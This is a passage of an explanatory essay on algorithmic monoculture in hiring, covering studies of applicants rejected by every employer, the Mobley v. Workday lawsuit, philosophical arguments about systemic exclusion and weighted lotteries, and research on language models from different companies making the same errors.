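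About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, these figures would have been about 3% (0.418⁴) and 0.02% (0.418¹⁰). Even a 50% rejection rate would give only 6% and 0.1%. For every number of applications, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was also above Bommasani and colleagues' own baseline, which adjusts for where each person applied.

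The result for ten applications is based on few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 applied exactly ten times, so 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is based on nearly 36,000 people, of whom about 3,600 got no recommendation.

These figures count positions, not employers. There were about three positions for every model, so someone who applied for several jobs at one company may have faced the same model each time. Four rejections may therefore have come from one employer, which is less serious than being rejected by four.

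Another difficulty is that applicants decide when to stop applying. People who get a job usually stop, while people who keep getting rejected may carry on, so unsuccessful applicants will be overrepresented among those with many applications. If every decision were independent but a recommendation halved the chance that someone applied again, roughly 7–9% of people with four applications would have no recommendation, close to the observed 10%. For people with ten applications, the figure would be about 0.3%, far below the observed 4%. Persistence could therefore explain much of the excess at four applications, but the effect would have to be much stronger to explain the excess at ten.

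### Simulating applications to every position

A pymetrics model always gives the same answer for the same game results, so Bommasani and colleagues could find out how people would have fared in screening for jobs they never applied for. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run each person's game results through 495 models. They got usable results for 939 people because the company's systems had changed over the years.

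Every one of the 939 people got a recommendation from at least one model, and the least successful got 52, or 11% of the total. That minimum is low enough to show that the models agreed closely. If they had decided independently at anything like their average rates, even the unluckiest person would probably have had more than 200 recommendations.

Nobody applies for 495 jobs, many of which would be in the wrong country or line of work. For a more realistic test, Bommasani and colleagues looked at which models had applicants in common. If someone applied for a job that used model A, and some of the other people assessed by A were also assessed by B and C, then that person might plausibly have applied for the jobs that used B and C as well. Including these possible applications increased the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from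 each person's set and counted how many it took before nearly everyone had a recommendation.

It took 25 models to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models had made independent decisions. Each extra application cut the chance of having no recommendation by about a quarter, instead of about half. The number of applications needed in practice could be higher, because two positions may use the same model and a recommendation only advances an applicant to a human recruiter.

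This is the study's best evidence of homogenization, because the researchers chose how many models assessed each person and persistence could not affect the result. But it doesn't show that the models' agreement was a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of whether the games predict performance at work. If many employers want people who plan well, and the games measure planning accurately, poor planners will do badly with most of the models for a legitimate reason, but the same pattern would be a shared mistake if the games mostly measure something irrelevant.

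### The experiment with 83,000 applications

Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the field experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* to find out whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern. For that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies between 2019 and 2021. Most jobs received eight applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively white ones. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days.

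No two applications to the same company used the same name, but names recurred across companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, age group, education and a few other traits. They then measured how often every company ignored the same person and compared that rate with the independence baseline.

| Applications per person | pymetrics: no recommendation | Expected if independent | Experiment: no reply | Expected if independent |
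|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | about 3% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | about 0.02% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

The pymetrics baselines in the table are rough estimates from the average rejection rate. In the experiment, the results were close to what independence predicts. The large gap at ten applications comes from only 124 fictitious people, and across all numbers of applications the differences were no bigger than chance would produce. The two sets of results differ in how the shut-out rates compare with their baselines. The pymetrics applicants were not shut out more often in absolute terms, and with four applications they were shut out much less often, because pymetrics passed more than half of applicants while the companies in the experiment replied to only a quarter.

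Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, likewise concludes that market concentration matters. The comparison supports this less than it appears to, because the experiment removed most of the reasons employers might agree about a real person.

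Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing and assigned work histories at random. As with Eckhardt and Lee's separately written programs, failures would coincide more often than chance predicts only if some cases were harder than others, and these applicants were nearly all alike. Race was one of the few lasting differences between them. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This gap is important evidence of discrimination, but it would raise the chance that two companies both ignore the same applicant by only about 0.01 percentage points.

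The experiment also did not test the stage at which pymetrics operates. When a company required a personality test or other assessment, Kline and colleagues filled in answers that were sure to pass. Real applicants with weaknesses might well get the same verdict from many separate human recruiters, as the patients in the skin study did from two dermatologists. A fairer comparison would follow the same real applicants as they apply to employers that share a vendor and employers that don't.

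### The four-fifths rule

The study also tested whether the models disadvantaged racial groups, using a standard from US employment law. Since 1978, federal guidelines have told employers to compare each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of "adverse impact". Such a ratio can prompt an investigation but does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal.

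Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the gap to be statistically significant. If a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, above the required 1.96, but with 50 in each group it is only 1.5, so the position would not count. Because they tested hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction that limits the share of false alarms.

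Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.90, well above the threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and calculating the ratios by job gives quite different results.

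| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

At the positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, their recommendation rate was on average about 29 percentage points lower than the most successful group's, as calculated from the last row of the table. The gap for Asian applicants at their affected positions was about 25 points. Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

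Averages can hide such gaps. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, two patterns that cancel out when averaged. Large reversals like this must have been rare, or more positions would have had adverse impact on white applicants, but small reversals are enough to hide a gap. If Black applicants were recommended half as often as white applicants for a quarter of the jobs they applied to and 3% more often for the rest, the overall ratio would still be about 0.9. Grouping positions by occupation still hid the problem in every group except architecture and engineering.

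About 60% of applicants did not give their race, and Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 did. They expect they missed some adverse impact as a result. Their results by race also concern one position at a time, so they don't show that the same Black or Asian applicants were rejected everywhere.

### Why models that passed a fairness test had adverse impact

These results are surprising because pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before using them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited this process in 2020 (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*). Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees were co-authors of the paper. The company tested each model on a group of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group. The auditors could not get a biased model past the test by tampering with the employer's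 data.

The auditors warned that past players might not resemble the people who apply for a particular job. A model that treats groups equally across a worldwide database can still treat them unequally among one bank's applicants. The company said it also rechecked models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover those checks.

Nobody has established what causes the racial gaps. In an interview with Smith (2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, stressed that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For instance, someone at the poverty line may have good reason to be more cautious about risk than someone who has never gone hungry. The models also learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. Either explanation could apply to a vendor with a single client, so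 the gaps are not evidence that monoculture causes discrimination.

Other vendors' tools may behave differently, particularly those that screen CVs instead of scoring games. Bommasani and colleagues know of no practical way to get comparable data from those vendors.

The four-fifths rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced that its lawyers had found the federal guidelines containing the rule unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines and projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be liable for neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected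 group.

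## Applicants rejected everywhere: the moral and legal dispute

Several employers had rejected Kyle Behm before he learned that they all used the same personality test, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan take his story from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), in which Cathy O'Neil argued that a bad test does far more damage when used at scale.

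Derek Mobley made a similar complaint in court in 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every application failed. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another rejected him for a job with requirements similar to those of the contract job he already had there. His complaint also alleges that Workday's tools use pymetrics.

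Rejecting someone everywhere because of race or disability is discrimination, which the law already covers, even when a tool does the rejecting. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether being rejected everywhere is a wrong in itself.

### Mobley v. Workday

US law forbids employers to discriminate by race, age or disability. Workday argued that these laws did not apply to a software vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it part of an employer's traditional job, deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward.

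The court asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool would not know this, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt as well, nobody would be liable.

Mobley could rely on the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate if it falls much more heavily on a protected group and the defendant can't justify it. According to the law firm Duane Morris, in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, the court called Workday the "common denominator" of his rejections. The court held that his "zero percent success rate", together with his allegations of bias in Workday's training data and tools, made disparate impact plausible.

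The rejections would be weak evidence without the other allegations, because someone with an independent 2% chance of getting each of 100 jobs would be rejected for all of them about 13% of the time.

In May 2025 the court allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. Workday wanted to restrict the group to people who had applied for many jobs, met the requirements for all of them and never succeeded. The court rejected this restriction in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) because the alleged injury was having to compete on an unequal footing, which can happen to someone who applies only once. Applicants could therefore join regardless of their qualifications, number of applications or rejection rate, although their qualifications might affect any claim for damages.

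The law, as the court has applied it here, does not treat repeated rejection by one vendor's tool as a harm distinct from discrimination. A 50-year-old whom a biased tool marked down once can join the case, but someone marked down 100 times because of their CV's layout has no claim under these statutes unless the layout is linked to a protected trait. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators' powers have the same gap, because systemic rejection need not follow race, age or any other attribute that agencies may investigate. They want agencies to monitor monoculture directly, since market concentration does not accurately measure systemic rejection either.

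Whether employers share a tool does affect how applicants can sue. The court let people who had applied to many employers proceed together because it saw Workday's recommendation system as a single policy that applied to all of them. If every employer had used its own tool, Mobley would probably have needed a separate case against each.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had backed Mobley against Workday's first attempts to end the case. But in April 2025, a few weeks before the court let Mobley notify other applicants, President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order was directed at agencies, not at private plaintiffs like Mobley.

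Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken the same position. The age claim was still pending in November. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March had changed little. In June the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

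More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse to certify nationwide classes that also allege race, sex and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the great majority of the 15,000. It also in effect denies that its customers form a monoculture, saying that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

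Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If this is right, something other than those features explains the unsuccessful applications to the nearly 500 employers, and it may explain many of the others. The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear them on 9 March 2027.

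### When an arbitrary decision becomes a wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the law's focus on discrimination is too narrow. They started from the claim that an employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason usually does not wrong the applicant.

Suppose a firm's software rejects anyone whose CV has a two-column layout, because the few such people in its training data happened to be bad at their jobs. The rule is arbitrary because it doesn't serve the firm's aims. But a firm has no general duty to applicants to pursue its aims efficiently. There are exceptions, such as when the firm has promised to use certain criteria or the rule is a proxy for race. Otherwise, the firm has mostly harmed itself, and the applicant can try elsewhere.

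If every firm in an industry uses the same software, an applicant it rejects is shut out of the whole industry, and an exclusion that serious requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that does predict performance may not be justified, because its only merit is that it helps the firms. Creel and Hellman therefore think the exclusion is wrong because of its scale, and that it gets worse as more firms use the rule and as the opportunities become more important. The people affected need not share a race, a sex or any other legally protected characteristic.

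Creel has since based this argument on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, which holds that an arrangement is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her unpublished manuscript, people whom a monoculture excludes could reasonably reject it if there is a feasible, cheap alternative that reduces systemic exclusion. An alternative that merely moved the exclusion to other people would not count, because those people could object just as reasonably. Creel prefers that each firm randomize some of its decisions.

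Shomik Jain and co-authors make a broader case in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). They treat a monoculture as a severe "bottleneck", the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's term for a point people must get through to reach the opportunities beyond it. A bottleneck can be severe and still legitimate, like the bar exam. Pluralism is a state in which no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity, so someone who does badly by one standard can succeed by another. Pluralism concerns how many routes are open to each person, not how many people end up with jobs.

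### Who is left out and how many

Hedden and Raghavan think the objection rests on a miscount. As Peng and Garg showed with a model, if the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm.

In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, which has six possible orders. C gets no job in the two orders that put C last, so if all six are equally likely, C's chance of being left out is 2/6. A candidate rejected by Firm 1 can still be hired by Firm 2, because the second job goes to the runner-up on the shared list.

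Under polyculture each firm has its own ranking, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. C is left out when Firm 1 ranks A or B first, as it does in four of its six rankings, and Firm 2 prefers the other of those two to C, as it does in three of its six. This happens in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, which is again one-third.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on firms ranking every applicant and going down the list until they fill their jobs. Screening tools often apply a cutoff instead. If a shared tool rejects B and C, Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 has nobody left to consider. Firm 2 must then lower its standard, look through the rejected applications or leave the job empty. Employers would presumably do one of the first two if they ran short of people, and the fixed-jobs argument would then apply again. But with thousands of applicants for each job, they may never run short.

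Sharing a screening tool also affects how many applicants get any human attention. Suppose the same people apply to four firms, and each firm screens out 40% of them. If the firms share a tool, 40% of applicants never reach a recruiter, compared with 2.6% (0.4⁴) if the firms use independent tools, though the number of jobs is the same.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the screen is worth little unless it leads to a job. They concede that it might give applicants some confidence or interview practice, and that some people may value human consideration for its own sake. But they reject Creel's suggestion that applicants who are screened out never had a chance, comparing them to a sports team that misses the playoffs but began the season with a chance of winning the championship.

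The comparison works for an applicant who could have prepared better, but less well for someone in Behm's position, if the tool was reacting to a condition he could do little about. Hedden and Raghavan also study the case in which algorithms make the whole decision, reasoning that if this extreme monoculture is fairly benign, milder ones probably are too. That inference is doubtful because a shared cutoff, unlike a shared ranking, can keep a person out no matter how many better candidates have already found jobs.

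The assumption that the number of jobs is fixed is reasonable for much of the labour market, but not every opportunity is limited in this way. A bank can usually lend to another creditworthy customer without taking a loan away from someone else. If lenders use different models with the same cutoffs, more people will find at least one willing lender, and some of them will be good borrowers whom a shared model would have refused. Monoculture in lending can therefore change how many people get no loan, as well as which people.

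### Whether monoculture shuts out whole groups

If monoculture changes who is left out, it might do so by excluding people of one race or sex. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. A shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten if it ranks all of them at the bottom. This might seem much less likely under polyculture, because all 90 algorithms would apparently have to do the same.

Hedden and Raghavan show why this is a mistake. A candidate can be left out under polyculture even if all 90 algorithms rank them second, because each firm may have a different favourite. If rankings are random, any given set of ten people has the same chance of being the ones left out under either system, about one in 17 trillion.

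The result depends on what is known about the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group or other at the bottom, monoculture will certainly shut one out, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm does, monoculture can't shut out a group, but polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan say none of these assumptions is obviously more realistic than the others.

But the risks are far from equal. One badly trained model could easily exclude all ten members of a group, whereas 90 unbiased algorithms would do so only by an extraordinary coincidence. Complete exclusion is also the wrong test. A tool that gives a group half its fair share of jobs is a serious problem even though some members are hired, and a fixed number of jobs doesn't prevent it. It matters more whether different firms' tools would be biased against different groups, so that the biases partly offset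 each other, or all against the same group, in which case polyculture would protect nobody.

Hedden and Raghavan make a good practical argument for monoculture, that a single algorithm is easier to check and correct than 90 that interact. Mobley's case partly supports this, since thousands of applicants have a single defendant, the vendor. But the case has taken more than three years, and the parties still disagree about whom the tools assessed.

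### Chances and repeated rounds

Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm determines in advance who will be hired, so everyone's chance is either 0 or 1, while most people seem to have a chance in between under polyculture.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that this has little to do with whether firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm can include randomness, and firms often experiment with the ones they use, while separate algorithms can be completely predictable. Suppose two firms each hire one candidate, and Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C while Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. B is left out if Firm 1 hires first, and C is left out if Firm 2 does. Once the hiring order is known, no candidate has an intermediate chance of being hired.

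They add that intermediate chances can be less fair than extreme ones. Suppose fairness would give two candidates chances of 90% and 10%. Always choosing the better candidate (100% and 0%) is closer to this than tossing a coin (50% and 50%). But if the fair chances were 70% and 30%, the coin toss would be closer.

In Peng and Garg's market with 25 firms, the comparison between monoculture and polyculture depends on whether applicants' chances are measured before or after they are assessed. Before assessment, monoculture gives more people a real chance of a job, because applicants somewhat below the middle have almost none under polyculture. After assessment, an applicant whom the shared algorithm has wrongly scored too low has no chance at any of the 25 firms for as long as they keep using that score. Creel's objection is much stronger if they use it for years.

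The last version of the objection is that if jobs last a year and everyone then reapplies, a monoculture might leave the same people out every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, and that when the person at the bottom of a shared ranking changes, so does the person left out. Polyculture can be less responsive. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B is left out, and is left out again the next year even if both firms completely reverse their rankings. Polyculture may also be more accurate, and accurate systems tend to give the same answer from year to year.

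These arguments show that polyculture does not guarantee turnover. They apply less well to the case that worries the critics, in which the shared algorithm is wrong about someone and the error can't be detected. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how a rejected applicant would have performed. Someone shut out by a mistake also can't build up the recent work experience that might correct it. A person whom accurate firms pass over every year has a different complaint from a person excluded by one uncorrected error, even if both are unemployed for equally long. In the second person's case, whether the error can be corrected matters more than the number of jobs.

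### How much control applicants have

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture leaves people too little room to improve their prospects. Under polyculture, a rejected applicant can rewrite a CV, practise for interviews and do better at the next firm. If one central score follows the applicant everywhere, this is impossible. They call this scenario a caricature, since a sensible shared algorithm would respond to education and other things people can change. But pymetrics comes fairly close to it by reusing game results for up to 330 days.

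More control is not always fairer, either. Under polyculture, applicants can improve their chances by sending more applications, which favours people with money. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT entrance exam and the other half accept only its rival, the ACT. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can compete in two separate pools. If all colleges then accept either exam, every student can apply everywhere after preparing for one, and the student who could prepare for both loses an advantage.

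The opposite worry is that a single algorithm is too easy to game, because everyone knows what to aim at. Real improvement raises an applicant's scores a little on many measures, while a trick raises the score a lot on one, so tricks work best when there is only one measure. Yet under polyculture an applicant might still benefit from gaming one firm's test, and averaging many tests into one shared score would make tricks less rewarding. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that considerations of control don't clearly favour either system, which seems right.

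### Choosing by weighted lottery

Creel's argument requires an alternative that imposes little burden and doesn't just move the exclusion elsewhere. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose lotteries in which people with stronger claims have better odds. Some public schools and medical schools have already admitted students by lottery, and hospitals have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

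The proposal draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. Broome holds that a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it, for instance because of need or merit. If two patients are alike in every relevant way and there is one kidney, both have a claim to it. Giving it to one outright ignores the other's claim, but tossing a coin gives both claims some weight. If one claim were slightly stronger, Broome thinks it would be odd for the other patient's chance to fall from one-half to zero. He therefore favours a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim.

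Jain and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Each person i has a score cᵢ between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim. In each round, one person is drawn with probability

wᵢ = cᵢ / (sum of the scores of everyone not yet chosen)

and the draws continue until no places are left. Suppose three applicants have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each of four firms has two interviews to give. The table compares always interviewing the top two with holding a separate lottery at each firm.

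| Score | Interview at one firm: top two | Interview at one firm: lottery | No interview at any of the four: top two | No interview at any of the four: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 85% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 42% | 100% | 12% |

The lottery cuts the weakest applicant's risk of getting no interview from 100% to 12%, while adding very little risk for the other two applicants. At least for interviews, then, it does not simply move the exclusion elsewhere. The drawback for each firm is that the average score of the people it interviews falls from 0.75 to about 0.67.

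The proportional lottery lowers the average score of those selected much more when the pool is large. If thousands of applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a firm can interview only a few, taking the top scores gives an average near 1. The lottery gives about 0.67, not far above the 0.5 expected from pure chance. With 2,400 applicants and ten interviews, even the best applicant would have less than a 1% chance of an interview. Jain and colleagues discuss compromises between a lottery and a strict ranking, and an employer would surely need one.

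Creel and Hellman suggested a kind of randomization that sacrifices less accuracy. It uses multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Each firm would pick one of these models at random for each applicant. Suppose two models have the same error rate but wrongly reject different people. If four firms all use one model, everyone it wrongly rejects is rejected by all four. If each firm instead tosses a coin between the two models for each applicant, on average only one in sixteen of those people is rejected by all four, and the expected error rate is unchanged. However, the firms would have to maintain two models, and anyone both models reject would still be rejected everywhere.

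Hedden and Raghavan dispute the basic case for lotteries. Job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal, and Broome gives no argument for a lottery among unequal claims except that he finds the alternative implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. If one patient needs a kidney slightly more than another, a lottery weighted 51 to 49 is not obviously fairer than giving the kidney to the patient who needs it more.

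Jain and colleagues' second argument does not depend on Broome. Employers observe only predictions of applicants' claims. In a widely used census dataset, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both a high earner and a low earner, so no model can reliably tell which of them have high incomes. A strict ranking treats small differences between such predictions as real differences between applicants.

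A single employer would not hold a lottery because of uncertainty alone, since the top-ranked candidate is still its best guess. The argument for a lottery is much stronger when many employers rely on the same guess, because its errors then harm the same people every time. But a lottery weighted by a flawed score has the same flaw. If a shared test gave someone like Behm a score near zero, his chance would be near zero at every firm, and he would do better with a second test that did not measure whatever the first had picked up.

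## Language models from different companies that give the same wrong answers

A second screening test can help a wrongly rejected applicant only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Employers who screen applicants with language models might hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, measures how much such models' mistakes differ. Peng and Nikhil Garg also developed the matching-market model with many firms.

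### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards that rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The data from Hugging Face's leaderboard included answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's HELM included answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

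Two accurate models agree whenever both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option. On average, they did so 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

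One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Two Meta models agreed on 97% of the questions they both missed, which is unsurprising because one is apparently an extension of the other that can also read images.

For a third dataset, 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. They then used regression to estimate how much each of several factors adds to the similarity of two models' errors.

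| | Hugging Face | HELM | CV ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Same wrong answer | Same wrong answer | Correlation of errors |
| Typical pair from different companies | 40% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

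On HELM, two models that are both well above average in accuracy would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both miss. Sharing a developer makes much less difference than accuracy does. This suggests that models are becoming more alike as they improve, and that switching companies offers less protection against repeated errors than it seems to.

More accurate models could also agree more often on wrong answers without becoming more alike. Suppose that a fifth of the questions are traps, on which every model that answers wrongly picks the same tempting option. On the other questions, models that answer wrongly choose evenly among three wrong options. Two weak models that each independently miss half of both kinds of question give the same answer on 47% of the questions they both miss. Two strong models that also miss half of the traps, but only 5% of the other questions,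 give the same answer on 97% of the questions they both miss, because nearly all of those questions are traps.

When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) describes a check for this in a test of numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. A faulty key would matter much more for very accurate models, because they make few real errors.

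### A simulated labour market

Kim and colleagues used the CV ratings to simulate hiring. In the simplest version, up to 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. This share was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company or when firms used each company's latest model. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get no interview, because the firms would all interview the same people.

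The simulation shows that the models agree far more than they would by chance, but not how many of the excluded applicants deserved an interview. The 20% does not measure unfair exclusion, because even firms that judged applicants perfectly would all interview the same quarter and leave 75% without an interview. A low figure means that firms disagree about who suits an identical job, so some of them must be wrong.

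In a fuller version, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, who had their own preferences among the firms. The results mostly matched Peng and Garg's predictions. Firms that all used the same model made worse hires, by the human ratings, than firms using different models, but applicants who found work got jobs they liked more. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase if firms ranked applicants at random.

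The best hires came from using each company's latest model. These models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the loss of variety.

### Forecasts, law and mathematics

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already been resolved. A forecast's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

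That number is much less impressive than it looks, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that 30% of questions resolve as yes, and that two people draw their forecasts from a hat, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their errors have a covariance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which comes entirely from the outcomes. Each person's errors have a variance of 0.21 + 0.25² = 0.2725, so the correlation is

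0.21 / 0.2725 = 0.77

The direction of the errors in Spiro is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *TimeSeek* (2026) avoids most of the problem by correlating only the size of errors. It reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between ten models and a prediction market, though these compare the models with bettors, not with each other.

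*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although the paper gives no chance baseline for this. A vote among all 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best single model.

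Voting helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the average model scored only 74.6% and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The failures clearly did coincide, because if models with these accuracies had failed independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the result doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers.

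Questions without answer options are a better test of joint failure. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote, can be right on at most 94.8% of them. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%.

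Chen also gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. The models almost never all failed the same question when they had the options, but they all failed the same ten questions without them. These are small numbers, and a mistake in the answer key or the grading would also count as a failure by every model. Still, multiple-choice benchmarks can understate how often models fail together.

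### Item response theory

Kim and colleagues' chance baseline treats all questions, and all wrong options, alike. Jo and colleagues, who again include Nikhil Garg, show how much this choice affects the result. They used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, using only the record of who got what right. In the version that Jo and colleagues used, the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

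P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and −1 gives 16%.

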